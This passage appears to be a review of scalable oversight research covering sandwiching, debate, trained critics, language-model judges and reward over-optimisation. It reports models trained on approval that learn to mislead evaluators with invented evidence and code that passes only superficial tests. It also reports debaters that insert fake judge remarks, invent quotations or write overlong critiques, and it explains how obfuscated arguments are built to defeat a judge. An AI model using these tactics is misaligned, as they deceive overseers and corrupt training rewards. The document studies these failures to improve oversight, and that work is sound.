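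Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. Showing people its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not significant.

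The other method split each question into parts and gave people the parts the AI was unsure about. It added 25 points on QuALITY and 10 on a fact-finding test, though these gains were measured on few questions. On deception, assisted people got no questions right. The AI had broken down the subject of each conversation, such as gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

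Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 questions on which both people and AI made many mistakes, including questions about unsafe actions and deceptive AI systems. Groups of three people scored 62.5% by vote, and a Claude Sonnet model scored 65.3%. An oracle that always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. Some of this gain over either alone is probably luck, as with the selection oracles for language models.

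Real selection methods achieved almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues picked the best selection rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and form of help. Even though they picked the rules after seeing the test results, those rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

With help, people's mistakes were also more like the model's. The researchers showed people three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage deference, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 20.6% with help, down from 36.7% without it. With a form of subtask delegation, tested with a Gemini model, people's accuracy on the questions that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while their overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Judged by overall accuracy alone, this would have looked like progress. For the candidate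 answers, the fall also reduces the best accuracy possible from combining people with Sonnet. Always making the right choice between Sonnet's answer and the person's would give only about 72% with help, compared with 78.0% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not establish that the help caused the differences.

People's advantage over models lasts longer when the task depends on something only they know. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to the documents that specify what a new website should do. A model asked the user simple questions, mostly to choose or rank options, and used each answer to decide what to ask next. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the final document met 55.4% of the user's requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation.

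The ordinary conversation was a weak baseline, because Google's coding tool met 46.4% of the requirements without asking the user anything. A language model also simulated most of the users, and another model graded the documents. But this gain has a different source from the gain on MMLU. A stronger model may learn everything its user knows about law or medicine, yet it still has to ask what kind of website the user wants. The method is therefore promising for telling a model what to do, but less so for checking whether the model has done it.

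### Training a model to win approval

None of the models so far was trained on the judgements of the people supervising it. In the full version of sandwiching, the model is trained on the non-experts' judgements, which makes reward hacking possible.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce output that people rate highly. One model answered QuALITY questions and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They were experienced readers and programming students, so the time limits simulated a lack of expertise.

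Collecting a human judgement for every training example would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues used rewards that approximated human approval. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to QuALITY questions and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

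| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Rise in wrong output accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two options ended up less accurate than chance. The trained model had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' own tests but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had asked either model to mislead people, and developers ordinarily use rewards of this kind.

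This weakens the argument that success with a static model is nearly as good as success with one that learns. A technique that is accurate before training may become less accurate once its verdicts are used as the reward. But Wen and colleagues did not test Bowman and colleagues' technique in this way. Wen's evaluators could not question the model or ask it for quotations, and might have caught more errors if they could. It is also unclear how the result would apply to larger models, which might improve at the task more easily but could also be more persuasive.

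The experiment also gives an unusually direct comparison between planted and natural faults. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to separate good behaviour from bad. The detector had scored 99.3%, on a scale where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training.

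## Debate, from human stand-ins to trained models

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment heard only one side, from a model that had learned to win approval. Debate adds a second model that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes. When researchers proposed this in 2018, no AI system could argue competently in ordinary language, so they tested the idea with stand-ins for almost every part. Researchers have since replaced many of these stand-ins, and results from trained debaters can now be compared with the earlier forecasts.

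### A debate about pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate, with a person deciding which side gave more true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

An opponent can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to about a million (2²⁰). One debater, Alice, gives a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that count the same way. After 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

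Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with a single adviser can settle only questions in NP, whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. But perfect play is a strong assumption, because it requires Bob to always know which half Alice has got wrong, even if working that out would take more computing power than he has.

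The first experiment used images instead of language. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, made different claims about which digit it was, and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. A search program chose each of the debaters' moves by trying 10,000 continuations, so the debaters needed no training. Their only advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole picture. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and many later experiments made the same substitution.

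| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | Debate, liar must commit to one wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate made a limited judge far more accurate, but much of the gain came from a rule that made the liar commit to one answer. That rule accounted for about half of the improvement with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. The researchers also played an informal version in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found that lying successfully was extremely difficult.

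The pixel game left out much of what could go wrong in a real debate, because neither side could lie about a pixel and six pixels were too few for a long or confusing argument.

### Experts and obfuscated arguments

People were the next stand-ins for advanced AI systems. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates at OpenAI between two people who understood a physics problem. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who found the problem confusing. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

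The early debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject. The researchers responded by making each debate narrow down to one disputed claim, as in the prime-number example. Dishonest debaters then made vague statements early on and later gave them whatever meaning suited their case. To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent, which could not adjust its story because it did not know how the debate had gone since. A program is easy to copy, but the researchers could only approximate this with people, for instance by having two people play each side.

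*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the next problem, *obfuscated arguments*, for which they found no remedy. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a few false steps, without knowing which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the false steps either. Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that mathematicians can prove is not prime but nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these two statements must be false, but anyone who could tell which for every X could factor the number.

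Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument with 100 sound steps, and the judge has no quick way to tell the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano also describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims to build on.

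The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments looked much the same. Some honest arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. The researchers studied only a few questions and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the faults in the obfuscated arguments. AI debaters may be better than people at both building such arguments and finding their faults, so the human debates do not show how serious the problem will be.

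Still, the human stand-ins revealed a weakness that the pixel game could not have shown, because each argument in that game was just a few pixels. Theorists have since designed a form of debate meant to avoid obfuscated arguments, as long as small errors in the debaters' probability estimates do not greatly change the result. None of the experiments described below used it.

### People debating a hidden story

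Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They preferred physics because they wanted concepts unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Hidden texts are an easy way to give debaters an advantage, and most later researchers used them, usually stories from QuALITY.

The first results came in 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate QuALITY questions for one turn or two. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found an improvement with a different design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2023 study attributed this improvement to three differences. Parrish's judges had a short time to read the story, while the 2023 judges could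 not read it. The 2023 judges could also question the debaters and decide when to stop.

Twelve of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Michael and colleagues designed the comparison condition, consultancy, to stand in for a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model defends a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

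| Who argued | Judge's accuracy, debate | Judge's accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the ten-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Given 154 debates and 96 consultancies, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference.

Michael and colleagues predicted that as debaters and consultants became more skilled, debate would become more accurate and consultancy less accurate. The judges' mistakes fitted this prediction. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a better debater would have used. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it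 more effectively.

But the trend comes from comparing only two kinds of debater, and neither of GPT-4's scores differed significantly from the human ones. GPT-4 may also have been bad at arguing for wrong answers because its training had rewarded honesty. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for one, compared with 60% when a person did.

The judges' scores were less encouraging than their accuracy. A judge's score was the log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued the session. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Human debates did better than this, averaging −0.89, but the other three conditions, which involved a consultant or GPT-4, did worse, averaging between −1.16 and −1.24.

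### Model debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues soon got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They kept the hidden stories and verified quotations, and used both people and models as judges. To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, they used *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N versions of each argument and another model picks the most persuasive one. The table shows results with a newer version of GPT-4 and N = 16.

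| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

Debate closed about 62% of the gap left by unaided judges when the judges were models, and nearly all of it when they were people. Its success with model debaters supports Michael and colleagues' view that GPT-4 failed earlier because it lacked debating skill.

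Khan and colleagues also compared more and less persuasive debaters. Judges were more accurate with the more persuasive debaters, because these debaters had improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. When consultants were more persuasive, judges were less accurate. The researchers took these results as weak evidence that training models to win debates might make their answers more truthful.

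Two precautions in this experiment mattered later. The model judges tended to favour longer arguments, so Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per turn. They also warned that their results depended on the verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

### Hidden information and ability

Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their judges differed from their debaters only in access to information. A debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting it, since the judge will understand the quoted passage about as well as the debater does. But a judge who lacks ability can have all the relevant information and still be unable to use it. For example, a novice can read every line of a proof without knowing whether it is valid, and quoting a line doesn't help. A future AI system might know facts its supervisor doesn't, but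 it might also reason in ways the supervisor cannot follow.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) called this kind of gap artificial. On questions about a text, every judge model was more accurate with the text itself than with a debate about it, so the debates were an imperfect way of passing on part of the text.

They also tested mathematics, logic, science and general-knowledge questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but beating a judge who answers without help is a harder test. The debaters in the following comparisons were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

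| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it. In the middle rows, debate gave a small benefit or none. Debate may have been at a disadvantage because the judges were language models trained much more on answering questions than on judging debates.

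The results were more favourable to debate when the main adviser chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges accepted the adviser's choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Training on these verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce the adviser's existing mistakes.

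### When the critic is better than the judge

By 2026, debate had clearly helped in some settings but not in others, and Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict which. Their judges could see the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle. A stronger model proposed an answer and also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with that answer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, where the judge heard only the proposer.

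They measured how well judges classified answers as right or wrong with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. This penalises a judge that calls every answer right. If 75% of answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of 43. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
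|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage did not predict whether debate would help.

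This explanation is still a hypothesis. In each of the five pairs, both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough by itself. The size of the gain also depended on how the judge's instructions were worded. With simpler instructions, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 points. This is especially useful for training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict. They caution that their experiment involved no training, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

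### Training the debaters

The debate proposal relies on rewards for winning, but none of the models so far had learned from such rewards.

Arnesen and colleagues trained models by having them debate QuALITY questions against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had forecast from best-of-N sampling. But the judges still could not read the story, and each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment did not test whether debate makes a model produce better answers of its own.

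In 2026 Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to solve mathematics problems, with a trained critic and a weaker model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with objections that had no substance. Qwen3-30B could solve most of the problems before training, so the researchers limited the length of its reasoning. It is hard to know how much of the result depends on that limit.

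*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems and a more capable model. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised that solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the debate condition, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

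The baseline was the same training without Bob. For the ceiling, a program replaced the judge and compared Alice's answer with the true one. The table gives Alice's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (baseline) | 72.6% | 0 |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique (debate) | 74.7% | 0.45 |
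| True answers (ceiling) | 77.3% | 1 |

The 45% is imprecise because the whole gap is less than five points and the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were at the lower end of its 95% interval, about 75.9%, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The difference between debate and the baseline is better supported because it comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. But the statistical analysis treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

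Peak accuracy also understates the practical benefit of debate. Finding the peak requires the true answers, which developers would not have for the tasks debate is meant for. When training continued past the peak, the baseline model got worse, while the debate model stayed close to its best. A developer who could not tell when to stop training would gain more from debate than the 2.1 points in the table.

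The baseline got worse because Alice learned to manipulate the judge. She claimed that problems were flawed, wrote in an authoritative tone, and inserted fake remarks from the judge or the critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline.

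### A critic that manipulates the judge

Bob also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to manipulate the judge unless something restricts them. They limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words, which stopped him from dominating but left him less room to explain a subtle error.

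Even with the limit, Bob did not become an honest critic. In most runs he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, which he did often early in training but rarely later, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. He learned to point out real gaps in her reasoning, but also to complain about harmless ambiguities in the wording of a problem. Debate reduced manipulation of the judge even though it did not require either side to be honest.

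Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob separately, using the true answers. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Better critics may therefore achieve little unless judges also get better at recognising good criticism.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still did better than the baseline, and letting Alice reply to Bob raised accuracy almost to the level debate reached with the normal judge. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge. This partly agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little, but suggests they can help a judge who cannot solve the problems alone. The debates also became less honest. Bob invented quotations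 from Alice's solution, and Alice answered with accusations in capital letters.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's peak accuracy was similar to its peak with normal instructions. This is a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following an instruction.

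Learning to manipulate the judge may also be easier than learning mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model's ability to solve new problems suffered more than its ability to convince the judge. They suggest that the model can exploit a weakness in the judge on any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

### Best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training

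Best-of-N sampling had given mixed forecasts of these results. It favors persuasive arguments, as training does, but it can choose only among arguments the model already writes. If a trick appears in one argument in 10,000, a set of 16 samples will include it only 0.16% of the time. Training rewards the model when it happens to use the trick, so the model uses it more often, which is how Alice's fake remarks spread. Eventually the trick may appear in nearly every argument.

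Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that choosing the best of four arguments made no real difference to accuracy, which they called a mildly negative sign for training. They used fewer samples than Khan and colleagues, chose among them differently, and mostly used tasks without text hidden from the judge, where judges depend less on what the debaters tell them.

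Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for debate training. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. Someone who relied on this result to predict the effect of debate training might have saved effort by leaving the critic untrained.

Training showed two effects that best-of-N sampling had not, though the tasks and models also differed. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn gave results no better than the baseline without a critic. They concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice. This makes sense if Alice keeps finding new ways to influence the judge, since a fixed critic cannot learn to expose them. Optimising Bob without a word limit also had a large negative effect.

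Khan and colleagues' experiment did better at predicting what happens without an opponent. Selecting more persuasive consultants made its judges less accurate, and two years later the judge's verdicts became less reliable as Alice trained without a critic. The experiment also exposed the bias towards longer arguments that Bob later exploited. Khan and colleagues had corrected for this bias by limiting each turn to 150 words, the same as the highest limit that Kenton and colleagues tested, so their positive result applied only to debates with that kind of restriction.

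### Predictions and outcomes

| Experiment and stand-in | What it suggested | What later experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018: an image classifier as judge, pixels as arguments | An opponent makes a limited judge much more accurate | Large gains with hidden stories, mixed results when the judge could see everything |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020: physics experts as debaters | Dishonest debaters can win with arguments whose faults nobody can find | Not directly tested; the trained models used simpler tricks |
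| Parrish and colleagues, 2022: people in short debates | Debate does not help judges | Reversed in longer debates with the story fully hidden |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023: skilled human debaters | Better debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less so | Confirmed with model debaters on hidden stories; weaker effect on other tasks |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024: best-of-N in place of training | Training models to win debates may make them more truthful | Judges became more accurate on hidden stories; a gain of 2.1 points in mathematics, with word limits |
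| Kenton and colleagues, 2024: best-of-4 in place of training | A mildly negative sign for training | Too pessimistic, since training with a critic helped |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026: untrained critics | One critique is enough | True with the normal judge, but a reply helped a weakened one |
| Gould and colleagues, 2026: best-of-N in place of training | Optimising the critic adds little | Critics that did not learn gave no benefit in preliminary runs |

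The results for trained models still depend on stand-ins. Both training experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems with known answers and a language model as the judge, and the reading questions in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment also had known answers. In mathematics, a critic can point to a specific wrong step. A persuasive but mistaken argument may be much harder to recognise when the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. Kenton and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether debate still helps in such cases.

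## Language models in place of human judges and raters

Language models judged many of the debates in the previous section, including those used to train the debaters. Human judges are expensive because experiments need so many judgments. If judges are right about half the time, a researcher needs about 390 judgments in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, and a training run needs far more. A model can supply them in hours, and researchers can rerun the experiment with one detail changed.

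A language model that replaces people in an experiment may need to give the same verdict as a person on each case, put competing methods in the same order, or show the same size of improvement. It can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so whether the results apply to people depends on which one matters. For example, if a method raises people's accuracy from 50% to 60% and the model's from 80% to 82%, the model's results correctly show that the method helps but greatly underestimate how much it helps people.

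### People and models judging the same claims

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Human and model judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. Across all their experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from humans and more than 75,000 from models.

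| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI but doubt that the benefit extends to weaker AI supervisors.

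A researcher who tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have given up on it, although the decline in Sonnet's accuracy could be due to chance. Testing only on GPT-5.2 would have led the same researcher to approve of it. The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so initial accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference in their results.

### The effect of different starting points

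However, initial accuracy could explain much of the difference between people and models. People started at 41.3%, so answering by coin toss after the debate would have raised their accuracy to 50%, giving them more than half of their actual gain. Answering that way would have lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 35 points. The human percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after it. With a sample that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

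The comparison also changes if we look at the share of errors that debate eliminated, after subtracting the new ones it caused. That share was 28% for people and 37% for GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 benefited more by this measure.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The relevant facts had probably appeared in the model judges' training data, so the debates gave them less new information. This fits Khan and colleagues' earlier finding that debate helped both human and model judges when the stories were hidden from them.

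Carro and colleagues also ran a version in which the models started near 50%. They instructed each model to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. Debate then raised GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%, both significant gains. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained about one point, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5. Starting lower gave some models more room to improve, but none gained as much as people did.

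Even this version doesn't reproduce an uninformed person. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when assigned a true belief and 13% when assigned a false one, so its average near 50% came from following instructions rather than from uncertainty. The models also had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its answer may have been unconvinced or may have been staying in character. A cleaner test would use facts that became known only after the models were trained.

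People and models also differed when Carro and colleagues had them judge in panels. When groups of people voted, debate raised the accuracy of the group's decision from 43.1% to 62.5%. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not a significant change, and seven copies did no better than three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 1,000 verdicts from one model are much weaker evidence than verdicts from 1,000 people. Discussion among seven judges drawn from five different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, though these judges also had different demographic personas.

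### Models with human personas

If ordinary models differ too much from people, researchers can try to make the models more like people. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim, with reference sources they could cite. The researchers then repeated the experiment with model judges and gave some of them the participants' demographic details and beliefs.

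| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with personas, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with personas, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Debate beat consultancy with all five kinds of judge, so any of the models would have correctly predicted which method worked better with human judges. The size of the advantage was harder to predict, since it was 10 points with human judges and 19 with Qwen.

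The models also predicted individual verdicts poorly. GPT-4o without a persona was almost exactly as accurate as people, but it agreed with the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree in 58% of debates (0.7² + 0.3²). The model's mistakes therefore overlapped with people's only a little more than they would by chance.

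In debates, personas did not make the models better at imitating people. Agreement was 66.1% with personas, about two points lower than without them, while accuracy rose by more than seven points. Rahman and colleagues reasonably see this accuracy as a reason to consider such models as supervisors, but a model that is much more accurate than the person it stands in for will give a wrong estimate of how well that person would do. In consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

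### A reward model in the role of the human

A language model can also replace the people whose preferences are used to train other models. In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It only approximates what people want, so raising the score it gives eventually makes the answers worse. This is called *over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking. Measuring it precisely would take more human comparisons than most researchers can afford.

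*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The study used this "gold" model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, it optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

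They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its original behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as its square root, these curves fitted the change in the gold score:

Best-of-n sampling: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α measures the early benefit of optimisation, and β how quickly the proxy's errors overtake it. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5. Halving β doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they could be optimised further before the gain started to fall.

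Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per question, then successfully tested it with up to 60,000. This was a real forecast, but it did not extrapolate far in *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so 60 times as many samples increased *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to people. The gold and proxy models had the same basic design and could share mistakes, and the gold model's labels contained no random errors. The experiment also treated the gold model's judgments as correct by definition, so it left out cases where the rater is mistaken about what is good. Wen and colleagues trained models that learned to exploit such mistakes in people by making wrong answers convincing.

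Later work found the same general pattern with other models and methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found a similar rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model. They also worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. It is roughly proportional to

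√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If K is not the limiting factor, increasing the data from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, and it also held when they added random errors to the labels. But Aouad and colleagues again used a gold reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, so the fit doesn't show that the same formula would hold for human raters.

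### Simulated raters and the ranking of training methods

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared simulated raters with people. They wanted to let researchers develop training methods cheaply on simulated preferences and then rerun the best ones on human preferences. They prompted OpenAI models in 13 different ways to act as a pool of raters, and randomly reversed a quarter of the choices used for training. They then trained and evaluated models using the simulated raters, and did the same using people.

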